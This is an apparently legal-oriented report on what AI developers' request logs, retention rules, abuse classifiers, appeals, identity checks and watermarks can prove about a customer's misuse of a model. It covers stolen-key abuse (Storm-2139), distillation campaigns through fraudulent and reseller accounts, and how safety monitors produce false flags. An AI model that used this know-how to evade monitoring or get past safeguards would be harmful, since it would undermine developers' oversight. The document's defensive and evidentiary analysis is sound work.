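| Tool calls | Conduct, causation | Any action that the model asked the lender's software to take |
| End-user identifier | Actor | Which user or employee a request came from, if the lender sent a code |
| Safety scores | Conduct | Whether the text resembled a forbidden use |

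The system prompt is the best evidence in the log of what the lender knew, because somebody at the lender wrote it. An instruction such as "address the applicant politely, as your answer goes straight to her" would be close to an admission that the lender knew nobody reviewed the answers. "A loan officer will check your recommendation" would help the lender, unless nobody had updated the prompt since the letters became automatic.

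The lender's letter program is separate from the model, and nothing it does reaches the developer. If the lender had let the model send letters itself, the log could reveal more. It would contain a tool call for a refusal letter, and the next request would probably contain the result that the lender's software returned, with a time. A delay of several hours between the two might mean that the software had held the letter for a loan officer to approve.

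Deployers don't have to send an end-user identifier. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends sending a hashed username or email address, so that OpenAI can tell a customer's users apart without learning who they are. Anthropic lets a platform create a profile for each customer it serves, with an optional real-world name, and attach it to requests. Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes these details as given "as the platform states them", without verification. A name in that field therefore proves only what the deployer told Anthropic, and tracing it to a real company or person takes a separate investigation. Some deployers reach models through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many developers' models with only a hashed identity attached. All of a customer's requests that lack an identifier share the same hashed identity.

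The lender had no obvious reason to send an identifier, since no applicant talks to the model. But if it had sent a code for the loan officer assigned to each file, the log might have shown the change in its process, with dozens of codes one week and none the next.

### The review that the log doesn't record

None of these fields shows whether a loan officer opened the applicant's file, because any review happens at the lender after the model has answered. OpenAI recommends that people check outputs before use, especially in high-stakes areas, and have access to the original notes, but its logs don't show whether a customer follows this advice.

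*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) measured a related problem in AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools. The agents needed certain facts to follow company policy in these tasks, but the researchers withheld them. The agents broke policy in 286 of 300 risky cases. Adding the rules to the system prompt, while still withholding the facts, reduced the number to 122. The effect varied by model, with 51 violations in 60 cases for GPT-5.4 nano and 15 in 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Similarly, a classifier that checks the lender's requests can have the full text of the review rule and still lack the one fact that decides whether the lender broke it.

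If that fact is recorded anywhere, it is in the deployer's records. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a hypothetical bank whose mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version and prompt templates were live, how it had configured the rollout, and who approved it. They note that this information is often scattered across a company's configuration files, software release logs and email threads. The lender's equivalent would be the record of the software change that connected the model's answers to the letter program, and the name of whoever approved it.

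The lender may not have kept its own copy of the requests either. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud can log each call to the model, but they must configure this and pay extra, according to AWS's *Monitoring and logging*. Google now switches on customer-owned logs by default for many calls to its Gemini models, including those from projects created since 26 October 2026. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, Google keeps these logs for 55 days unless the customer chooses a shorter period or turns logging off. A deployer subject to the EU's six-month rule would have to save the logs for longer.

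### How long the content survives

The developer usually deletes its copy of the logs within two months. The retention periods below come from OpenAI's guide to its API data, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Google's *Additional usage policies* for the Gemini API, and, for Google's cloud platform, *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

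| Service | Ordinary content | Flagged content | Safety scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | As for content |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years if flagged |
| Google Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period | No separate period |
| Google Cloud, Google's ordinary models | No abuse log | Prompts for up to 90 days | No separate period |

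These are defaults, with many exceptions. Google Cloud exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from this logging by default. A Google Cloud page from 2025 gave 30 days for flagged prompts, not 90, so a party to a dispute needs the version that applied at the time, as with the usage policy. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company doesn't retain conversation content by default except for certain models, but its general article allows up to 30 days, so a lawyer should ask what Anthropic actually has.

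Deployers can also extend retention without meaning to. OpenAI keeps the contents of its Conversations service until the customer deletes them. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days, where a batch job is a set of requests submitted for later processing. If the lender screened its applications in a nightly batch on Anthropic's service, Anthropic would have their content on file even under a zero data retention agreement.

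Logging is compulsory for some models. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs for at least 30 days for what it calls Covered Models, which now include the Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 families. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards, and each may look harmless on its own. Staff can't read the retained text by default. When an approved reviewer opens it, usually after a flag, the system records the access in a log that reviewers cannot alter.

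The company that trained the model may not hold the log. When customers use Covered Models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stays with the cloud company, though Google Cloud customers who want Claude Fable 5 must agree to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe responsibility for managing the risks of AI agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and evidence of misuse can be similarly spread out.

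#### What zero data retention leaves

A developer that grants zero data retention gives up most of its evidence of how the deployer used the system. It still has the account records, the times and sizes of requests, and the bills. Even under such an agreement, Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

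Many deployers send a structured output schema, a template of the fields that the model's answer must contain. OpenAI classes the schema as system data, not customer content, so it may remain on record even under an arrangement that excludes content. If a lender's schema had a field called "letter_to_applicant", that would strongly suggest that the model was writing to applicants directly.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced a compromise called Private Safety Processing. Customer content stays on servers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI the category and severity of an alert without the text behind it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with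 Anthropic's compulsory logs. Anthropic has since announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, it will let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud, and in the meantime some eligible customers can use Fable models with zero data retention for internal applications.

These systems may be good at stopping misuse, but they give the developer little evidence to show a court. OpenAI would have a dated entry such as "cyber, high severity", while the customer would have the text needed to check it. The customer could share that text to support an appeal if it had an innocent explanation, and withhold it if not.

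OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then retain and read content that its classifiers flag. It must first notify the customer in writing, which helps to prove that the customer knew of the concern but gives a dishonest customer time to move elsewhere.

#### When the dispute comes late

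Suppose the applicant's lawyer first writes to the developer on 15 January, almost four months after the refusal. Under the default retention periods, OpenAI or Anthropic would have deleted the content by 20 October, and Google would have deleted Gemini API content by 14 November. The developer would have only metadata, which could not prove that the file mentioned maternity leave or that the answer was "decline".

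In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, so a letter in early October would have saved the content. More directly, the police or another government agency can ask a company to preserve data for 90 days, as Anthropic notes in a report on such requests. Neither a letter nor a request helps once the content has been deleted. Keeping content for longer would help, but it would reduce the privacy of every applicant whose file the developer stored.

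If the lender's traffic had been flagged, Anthropic could keep the content until September 2028 and the safety scores until September 2033. For the last five of those years, no text would remain to check the scores against.

### How a flag arises

A flag usually starts with a classifier, a model that scores how closely text resembles a category of forbidden use. It might give one request 0.93 for weapons instructions and another 0.04. The developer picks a threshold, say 0.8, and its software flags any request that scores higher. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent requests, such as a chemistry teacher's.

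OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists reasoning models, user reports, blocklists and hash-matching as sources of flags, in addition to classifiers. Hash-matching compares files against a database of known illegal material. A hash match is the strongest evidence of these because it identifies a particular file and doesn't require interpreting text.

A single flag seldom leads directly to a penalty. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 into risk levels. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue for a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model. Requiring repetition makes sense because false flags add up when a deployer sends many requests. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless requests at random, a deployer that sends 1,000 harmless requests a day has a 63 per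 cent chance of at least one false flag on any given day.

Human review, if it happens, comes after the automated flag. OpenAI's staff "may review flagged content", and Google's staff may assess it and "either confirm or correct the classification". A developer that cites a flag in court should therefore expect to be asked whether anyone read the flagged text.

A flag alone proves only that a classifier scored a text above a threshold on a certain date. It is some evidence of what was done, but almost none of who did it, what they knew or what resulted from it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that the company's systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research, and that if a customer sends no identifiers for its users, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the entire organisation. A recorded suspension may therefore mean only that one user out of thousands behaved suspiciously.

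A warning followed by the same conduct is much better evidence, but the lender would probably never have received one. OpenAI's published criteria for blocking individual users concern suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, which a loan file does not resemble. The lender broke a rule about what happens after the model answers, so the absence of flags is not evidence that it complied.

### Why most flags can be wrong

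Suppose 100 of a developer's 1,000,000 accounts are breaking the rules, and its classifier catches 90 per cent of the violators and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other accounts. It would flag 90 violators and about 1,000 innocent accounts, so only about 8 per cent of the flags would be correct. Because violators are so rare, even a tiny error rate among innocent accounts produces far more false flags than correct ones. In this example, a flag alone falls far short of the civil standard of proof, which requires a probability of more than 50 per cent.

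If the developer runs every flagged account through a second check with the same error rates, and the errors are independent, 81 violators and one innocent account remain flagged. About 99 per cent of the flagged accounts are then violators, but the developer misses 19 violators instead of 10.

The accuracy of the flags depends on the two checks making independent errors. If the second check wrongly upholds one in ten of the first check's false flags, 100 innocent accounts remain flagged alongside the 81 violators, and only 45 per cent of the flags are correct. For more than half to be correct, the second check must reject about 92 per cent of the false flags. If it repeats all of the first check's errors, the share of correct flags stays at about 8 per cent.

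Two automated checks of the same text are likely to share errors. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, reports that language models used as detectors produce many false positives on safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. A penetration tester's question about a software flaw could therefore lead both checks to flag it wrongly. Both could also miss the same harmful content, since the survey notes that an apology in a response can lead a model acting as judge to rate the content as safer than it is. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, the monitor that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 runs a fast classifier to find cyber and biology content, then passes that content to a reasoning model that applies the policy. The two steps do different jobs, which should reduce the overlap in their errors, but both work from the same conversation.

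A human reviewer who sees only the flagged text and the label "cyber abuse" isn't a fully independent check either. A better second check adds new information. For example, Google may email a customer about its use case, and the answer could show that the account belongs to a hospital's security team.

The starting population matters just as much. If the developer looks only at 1,000 accounts that outsiders have already complained about, and 100 of them are violators, the same classifier flags 90 violators and about one innocent account. A flag is therefore much stronger evidence when it supports a specific complaint than when it is the initial reason for suspecting someone. An account that a classifier picked out of a million should get the most careful human review, even if its score is the same as that of an account someone complained about.

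### Published error rates

Developers publish few error rates for the classifiers behind their usage policies, and the figures they do publish measure different things.

In January 2025, Anthropic reported that classifiers built to block questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and cut the success rate of a set of synthetic attacks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. A version from January 2026 refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. That is 500 refusals per million requests, though a few may have been justified. These rates are per request and cover narrow, well-studied subjects, so they can't be assumed to hold for a rule about loan decisions.

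*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared a language model with human reviewers at labelling images and videos, using a set that policy experts had labelled. The model's accuracy was within about 3.2 per cent of the reviewers', and its F1 score, which reflects both missed violations and false alarms, was within about 0.5 per cent. Taking the majority of three model labels caught more violations with fewer false alarms than a typical single model, so additional labels can help even when their errors overlap. A majority of three people also differed measurably from one person working alone. Human review therefore has an error rate too, and a developer who relies on one reviewer to confirm a violation should be ready to state it.

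Appeals give another rough measure of how often bans are mistaken. Anthropic (2025) banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and overturned 1,000 bans, or about 3 per cent of those appealed. In the second half, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, again about 3 per cent. If every unappealed ban in the first half was correct, about 1,000 bans were mistakes, or one in 690. If the appealed bans were typical of all bans, the number was closer to 20,000. People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, but many may not bother when they can open another account.

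Anthropic's ban and appeal figures don't measure a classifier's accuracy, because the company also bans accounts created from unsupported countries and decides the appeals itself. The figures also combine consumers and businesses, so they are of little use for estimating how often Anthropic misjudges a deployer.

### What a reviewer's finding should record

An undated note reading "confirmed violation" would be nearly useless as evidence two years later. A complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, describes a similar problem from the user's side. The writer, who was building ordinary business software, received a warning and appealed with a full description of the project. The reply named neither the prompt that triggered the warning nor the part of the policy it allegedly breached. If the company's own files also lack those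 details, it would struggle to defend the decision.

A finding that could support a misuse claim needs at least these entries:

- The rule applied, quoted from the version in force on the day of the conduct.
- The evidence the reviewer read, with request numbers and times, and what they could not see.
- The model version, the classifier version, the score and the threshold.
- The deployer's reply, or the date of the question it failed to answer.

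The classifier version matters because developers retrain these systems and change the instructions that guide them. A text that scored 0.93 in September may score 0.6 on the next version. Without the version number, nobody could tell whether a difference in scores came from the text or the classifier. The platform in the labelling study periodically retests its system for this kind of drift.

Recording what the reviewer could not see prevents a common overstatement. For example, a reviewer who read forty of a lender's requests could write that the lender was using the model for credit decisions and that the requests didn't show whether anyone reviewed the results. Writing that the lender refused credit without human review would go beyond the evidence, even if it seemed likely.

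The deployer's reply may be the most valuable entry in a case like the lender's, where the content is harmless and the classifier has nothing to detect. If the lender had told the reviewer that a loan officer read every refusal, the developer could use that answer much as it would use a signed end-use statement.

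## Cloud abuse investigations: finding who was behind an account

Cloud companies dealt with abusive customers long before they hosted AI models. They rent out computers that they don't supervise. When one is used in an attack, they know its address and the time, but they have to work out who was using it, and they routinely ask the customer for an explanation. A developer that accuses a deployer of misuse has much the same problem, because its logs identify an account but not the person using it.

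### From complaint to suspension

If a hospital's server receives thousands of login attempts from an internet address that belongs to AWS, the hospital can report them to AWS. According to AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs*, the company asks for the date and time in a standard format and lines from the network log. The time matters because cloud companies reassign addresses, so a different customer may have the address a few days later. A cloud company can also open a case based on its own monitoring.

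AWS staff then identify the customer who controls the machine and notify them. AWS mediates between the two sides where needed, but shares information only with that customer's permission. The hospital may see the attack stop without learning who was behind it.

AWS expects the customer to explain what it has done to prevent a repeat. If the customer doesn't reply within 24 hours, AWS may block its resources or suspend the account. AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs* allow a customer to ask for more time in exceptional cases if it gives a reason. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for websites, also asks for a reply within 24 hours. Cloudflare's *Abuse report obligations* recommend an abuse contact address that reaches several people, because a company could lose its service if a notice went only to an employee who was away.

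The cloud company can often settle a complaint like the hospital's from metadata alone, because connection records show whether the machine made thousands of login attempts.

A customer who disputes the complaint can reply to the notice. A customer who suspects a suspension but never received a notice should write to AWS from the address registered for the main account or for security matters, which also serves as a simple identity check.

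The standard of proof is low. Under an older version of its service terms, AWS could act if it "reasonably believe[d]" that a customer's content broke the law or the agreement. The customer had two business days to remove the content. OpenAI's terms use almost the same words. Cloudflare asks customers for whatever they think is relevant to its "assessment of the abuse report". A company can reasonably believe something that turns out to be wrong, so the hospital's log would probably meet the reasonable-belief standard even if an intruder had taken over the customer's machine.

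A company can also cut off access without identifying anyone. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes investigators working out who is responsible "where the evidence allows", and then banning the accounts.

### Storm-2139 and the customers whose keys were stolen

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over access to Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft's cloud customers use OpenAI's models. According to its complaint, Microsoft had discovered that July that someone was using API keys stolen from paying customers, some of them American companies, to generate content that its rules forbid. The group sold access to others, along with software for making harmful images. Microsoft later named the group Storm-2139 and divided its members into people who built the tools, supplied them or used them.

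Microsoft's account records led to the wrong people because each request carried a valid key in a victim's name. If Microsoft had relied on those records alone, it would have accused its own customers of making the images. It didn't know exactly how the group had obtained every key, but it alleged a pattern of systematic theft and later described credentials that customers had left exposed in public places.

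Most of the records that identified the defendants came from outside those accounts. The stolen keys led Microsoft to the software and servers that relayed the requests, and the court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft said the seizure disrupted the group and helped the investigation. After the court unsealed the papers in January 2025, members discussed the case in online channels that Microsoft was monitoring and guessed at one another's identities. Some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame other people.

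In February 2025, Microsoft amended the complaint to name four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had identified two more in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. These were allegations in a civil suit. An email in which one suspect blames another is weak evidence by itself because the writer has an obvious motive to shift blame, but an investigator can compare it with hosting records and the chat messages.

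Most developers who suspect a deployer of misuse will have weaker evidence than Microsoft, which had a court order, a seized website and a group of people who panicked in public. An ordinary abuse team has the account, the requests and any reply from the customer.

### Anthropic's model-copying cases

Anthropic has published much more than other developers about how it connects accounts to organisations. Its cases concern distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train a competing model on Claude's outputs. The accused laboratories were in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude, and allegedly reached it through resellers and false accounts, so they were not ordinary deployers.

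Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from February, accused three Chinese laboratories of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It claimed "high confidence" in each attribution. The signals it reported differ a good deal in what they can prove:

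| Signal | What Anthropic reported | An innocent explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| IP addresses | Addresses correlated within each campaign | Unrelated customers sharing a network or a relay service |
| Payment methods | Accounts in the DeepSeek campaign shared them | One reseller paying for many clients |
| Timing | Synchronised DeepSeek traffic; MiniMax traffic that fitted its public product plans | Scheduled jobs, or general interest in a new release |
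| Request metadata | Led to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff | An employee's private use, or a false name |
| Reports from other companies | In some cases, partners saw the same actors on their platforms | Companies repeating one another's mistakes |

IP addresses, payments and synchronised timing are good evidence that many accounts belong together, but much weaker evidence of who is behind them. If 500 accounts are paid for with the same few cards, somebody is probably running them all, but it could be a reseller with hundreds of separate clients. The attribution to a named laboratory depends mainly on the metadata, the product plans and other companies' reports.

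Anthropic hasn't specified which metadata fields matched the staff profiles, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is. Anyone can type a false name into a form, but a field that software fills in automatically is harder to fake consistently over millions of requests. A true match could also reflect one researcher's private use of Claude, but that is unlikely given the 3.4 million exchanges across hundreds of accounts that Anthropic reported for Moonshot.

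Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and compared the traffic with MiniMax's published plans. The match is strong timing evidence because few other companies' plans would have fitted as well. Anthropic also reported that the campaign moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's launch, but this is weak evidence because plenty of legitimate customers also switch on launch day.

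#### The September report

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) extended the accusations to seven Chinese laboratories. Its totals cover different periods, so daily averages make a better comparison:

| Laboratory | Exchanges attributed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
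| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

Anthropic gave no totals for the other two, SenseTime and MiniMax. It accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax of running a resale service through a shell company. It inferred MiniMax's purpose partly from the shell company's catalogue, which offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax.

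According to the report, when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In February, Anthropic had described a single reseller network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests. An investigator who attributes a whole account to one laboratory could therefore blame it for somebody else's traffic.

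Anthropic alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded requests from users of its own Kimi models to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and showed the users Claude's answers as though Kimi had written them. One of these users was an engineer building a system for a large Chinese state company. If the allegation is right, he wrote the request, Moonshot forwarded it, and a relay service passed it to Claude through an account in a false name. Other accounts on such relays used keys stolen from legitimate businesses. The engineer had no way of knowing that Claude was involved, so nobody could fairly accuse him of breaking Anthropic's terms.

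### What an outsider can check

Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but it published mostly totals, descriptions of methods and conclusions. To test the Moonshot attribution, an outsider would need the account list, the matching metadata and the rule Anthropic used to decide which requests counted.

The September report disclosed more about a different case, which is also closer to ordinary misuse by a deployer. The operator of a group of dating apps built Claude into them to play fake people, with roughly three AI personas for every real person. Anthropic listed web domains, an IP address, app names and software package names, so outsiders can look up who registered them. The system prompt read like that of an ordinary companion app, and neither the deception nor the charges to users were visible in any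 single exchange. Anthropic also drew on the operator's developer documentation, which described a feature that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the app.

For the copying cases, outsiders can at least compare figures. In a June letter, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Three months later, the reported total was over 151 million for May to July. Anthropic put the peak at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so even at that rate the additional 122 million would have taken about 40 days. The published material doesn't show whether the campaign ran close to its peak for weeks after the letter's count ended or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to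 Alibaba.

Governments and competitors provide some support. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, named five of the companies on Anthropic's September list, plus StepFun. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that OpenAI and Google had described similar attempts on their own models in February. OpenAI also accused Moonshot on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI's observations are a partly independent check because its servers are separate from Anthropic's, but the two companies share intelligence and both compete with the accused.

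The advisory also contains an easily found mistake. It dates one DeepSeek campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied in that period. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The agencies may have merged two periods, but in court a defendant's lawyer would start by challenging that list.

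Even complete proof of access to a model wouldn't show what effect that access had. The United States accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by copying American ones. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) replied in July that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. The September disclosures strengthened the claim that Moonshot harvested Claude's answers, but account records can't measure how much of K3's ability came from them.

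#### The replies

Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) found no official response from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax the day after the February accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Alibaba, also accused, had not answered a request for comment by 25 June. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who attributed the allegations to American anxiety about losing technological dominance. Anthropic added SenseTime to its list in September.

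China's government has been more direct. The Commerce Ministry's first response, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that on 9 September the ministry called the American allegations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere.

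The ministry denies the conduct and, by arguing that the practice is common, disputes whether there is a rule worth enforcing. The second argument doesn't help much against a contract claim, since a service's terms can forbid an ordinary technique. As for the denial, no laboratory can rebut a specific log entry until Anthropic publishes one.

### When the suspected customer is innocent

On 24 November 2026, a user of the discussion site Hacker News asked how a company could prove that it was not distilling Anthropic's models. The user said that Anthropic had accused the company of collecting Claude's answers to train a model and had given it 24 hours to show otherwise. According to the post, the company trained no models. The user suspected that the company's automated regression benchmarks, which ran every time it changed its AI settings, had prompted the accusation.

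None of this is confirmed. Cornelißen (2026) notes in the German article *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* that the post's writer is anonymous, did not publish Anthropic's message and added nothing in the discussion. Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November. A company that was copying Claude could have written the same post. The post still drew over 450 points, probably because many readers run similar tests.

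A regression benchmark is a fixed set of inputs that a company reruns after each change to see whether the answers are still right. Suppose the lender keeps 2,000 old loan files and wants to compare five versions of its system prompt. It would send 10,000 nearly identical automated requests in one evening and store every answer. Because the lender asks for reasons along with each recommendation, its requests may also look like an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says it looks for repetitive prompts, high volume in a narrow area and attempts to draw out step-by-step reasoning. Its strongest examples also involve hundreds of coordinated accounts, which the lender wouldn't have. But a classifier that checks one account at a time can't use that difference, and copying a model is rare enough that even an accurate classifier would flag many innocent customers. Cornelißen mentions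 another user in the same discussion who reported being flagged for "reasoning extraction" during routine work on tax forms.

Several commenters thought a leaked key was more likely. According to Cornelißen's summary of Anthropic's September report, most keys in the trade for stolen access came from legitimate customers who had accidentally exposed them, for example in public code or a published app. The thief's copying then appears under the customer's name, and the usual terms hold the customer responsible.

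Shared accounts cause a similar confusion on a smaller scale. If three teams and a contractor use one key, the developer sees a single customer whose behaviour changes oddly from hour to hour. The US agencies advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with enterprise-scale traffic. An honest company that moved an existing product to a new supplier could show both signs, and so could a small firm whose staff all use one login.

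A wrongly suspected customer may never learn of the suspicion. The agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected copying, and *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that they want this done without telling the user, for requests that developers judge malicious with high confidence. This makes some sense against a laboratory that would otherwise open new accounts. If the target were the lender, however, the altered answers could decide real loan applications. An applicant's lawyer would then ask whether the mistaken "decline" came from the model or the countermeasure. A developer that hadn't recorded the change could not answer, and would be in a poor position to blame the lender for the harm.

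### Records that could clear a deployer

The customer in the Hacker News post had to prove a negative in a day, and the records that would help are ones it must have created beforehand. Some follow Cornelißen's advice to teams that use Claude:

- **Separate keys for production, tests and benchmarks.** The customer can then trace a suspicious burst of traffic to one purpose and switch off a single key without stopping its product.
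- **A usage log with the volume, purpose and triggering process of each run.** It lets the customer explain the traffic in terms that the developer can compare with its own figures.
- **The test program and its change history.** If a run of 10,000 requests began two minutes after an engineer changed the system prompt, the regression-test explanation becomes much more convincing.
- **Outgoing network records.** Requests that reached the developer but never left the customer's systems probably came from somebody else with its key.
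- **Storage and computing records.** Stored answers that went only to a test report, together with the absence of any spending on model training, make copying unlikely.

Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of software, lets an engineer set the date on a change. A copy of the change history on a separate hosting service that keeps its own record of when each change arrived is therefore better evidence. Comparing the change history with the developer's request times gives stronger evidence still, because neither company controls both records.

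An honest customer that receives only an accusation and a deadline can't check whether a leaked key was to blame. The developer needs to tell it which key, times and source addresses aroused suspicion so that it can compare them with its own records. The developer may worry that these details would help a real copier, but it could give the key and the hours without explaining how its classifier works.

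The 24-hour deadline in the post, if it was real, matches the one AWS and Cloudflare use for abuse reports. It suits an attack in progress, where the customer must first stop the machine. Explaining three weeks of requests takes longer, so a developer could reasonably suspend the suspicious key at once and allow more time for the explanation. AWS also allows more time when a customer gives a good reason. Either way, the lender should save the old key's logs and then change its keys that day.

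### What identity checks add

Developers have begun to ask some customers to prove who they are. In February, Anthropic reported that it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people setting up false accounts used most often. By September, Anthropic could require proof of identity when its systems detected activity such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it banned accounts that failed to provide it.

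A check like this makes false accounts harder to create. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring a government-issued identity document from organisations that wanted some of its models, and one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under such a rule, verifying a network of 20,000 accounts in one quarter would take 20,000 documents. The check also gives the developer a real person to contact, who may be a witness. If the lender's sister company had opened the account used to screen loans, the verification record could show this even if the bills went to the lender.

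Failing verification is weak evidence of misuse. A customer copying the model would fail, but so might a small firm whose director was on holiday when the request arrived. A failed check supports banning the account but little more, like an export inspection that officials could not complete.

A customer can also pass an identity check while hiding who owns it. The shell company that Anthropic links to MiniMax has no obvious connection to its parent and doesn't disclose one. A developer that asked only for a registration certificate and a director's passport might have accepted it, so verification needs to cover ownership as well as the person who signs up. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them.

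None of this protects a verified customer whose key is stolen. The companies in the Storm-2139 case were paying customers whose identity was never in doubt, which made their keys worth stealing. If developers verify more of their customers, thieves will have more reason to look for verified customers' keys. To determine whether a customer lent its key or had it stolen, the developer would still need the source address and time of each request, and the customer would need its own records from the same hours.

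## Watermarks, signed outputs and model fingerprints

Some disputes start with a letter, an image or a finished product whose source model is unknown, whereas investigations of a stolen key or a false account start with the account and look for the person behind it. To blame a deployer, a developer must first show that its own model was involved. It can look for a statistical pattern in the text, a signed note attached to the file, or traits the product inherited from its underlying model.

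### Counting favoured words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one partly at random. A text watermark hides a pattern in those random picks. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with first tying the picks to a secret key. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) dates his proposal to 2022.

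Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the version that is easiest to follow in 2023. As *WaterJudge* (2024) describes it, the software uses the previous token to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then raises the scores of the green tokens a little, so that the model picks them more often. The lists change at every step, so a reader notices nothing. A detector that can rebuild the lists counts the green tokens and compares the total with what chance would produce:

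z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

T is the number of tokens checked, g is the number of those on the green list, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary in each green list. Text written without the watermark should contain about γT green tokens. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually strays from γT by chance, and z is how many standard deviations the count is above γT.

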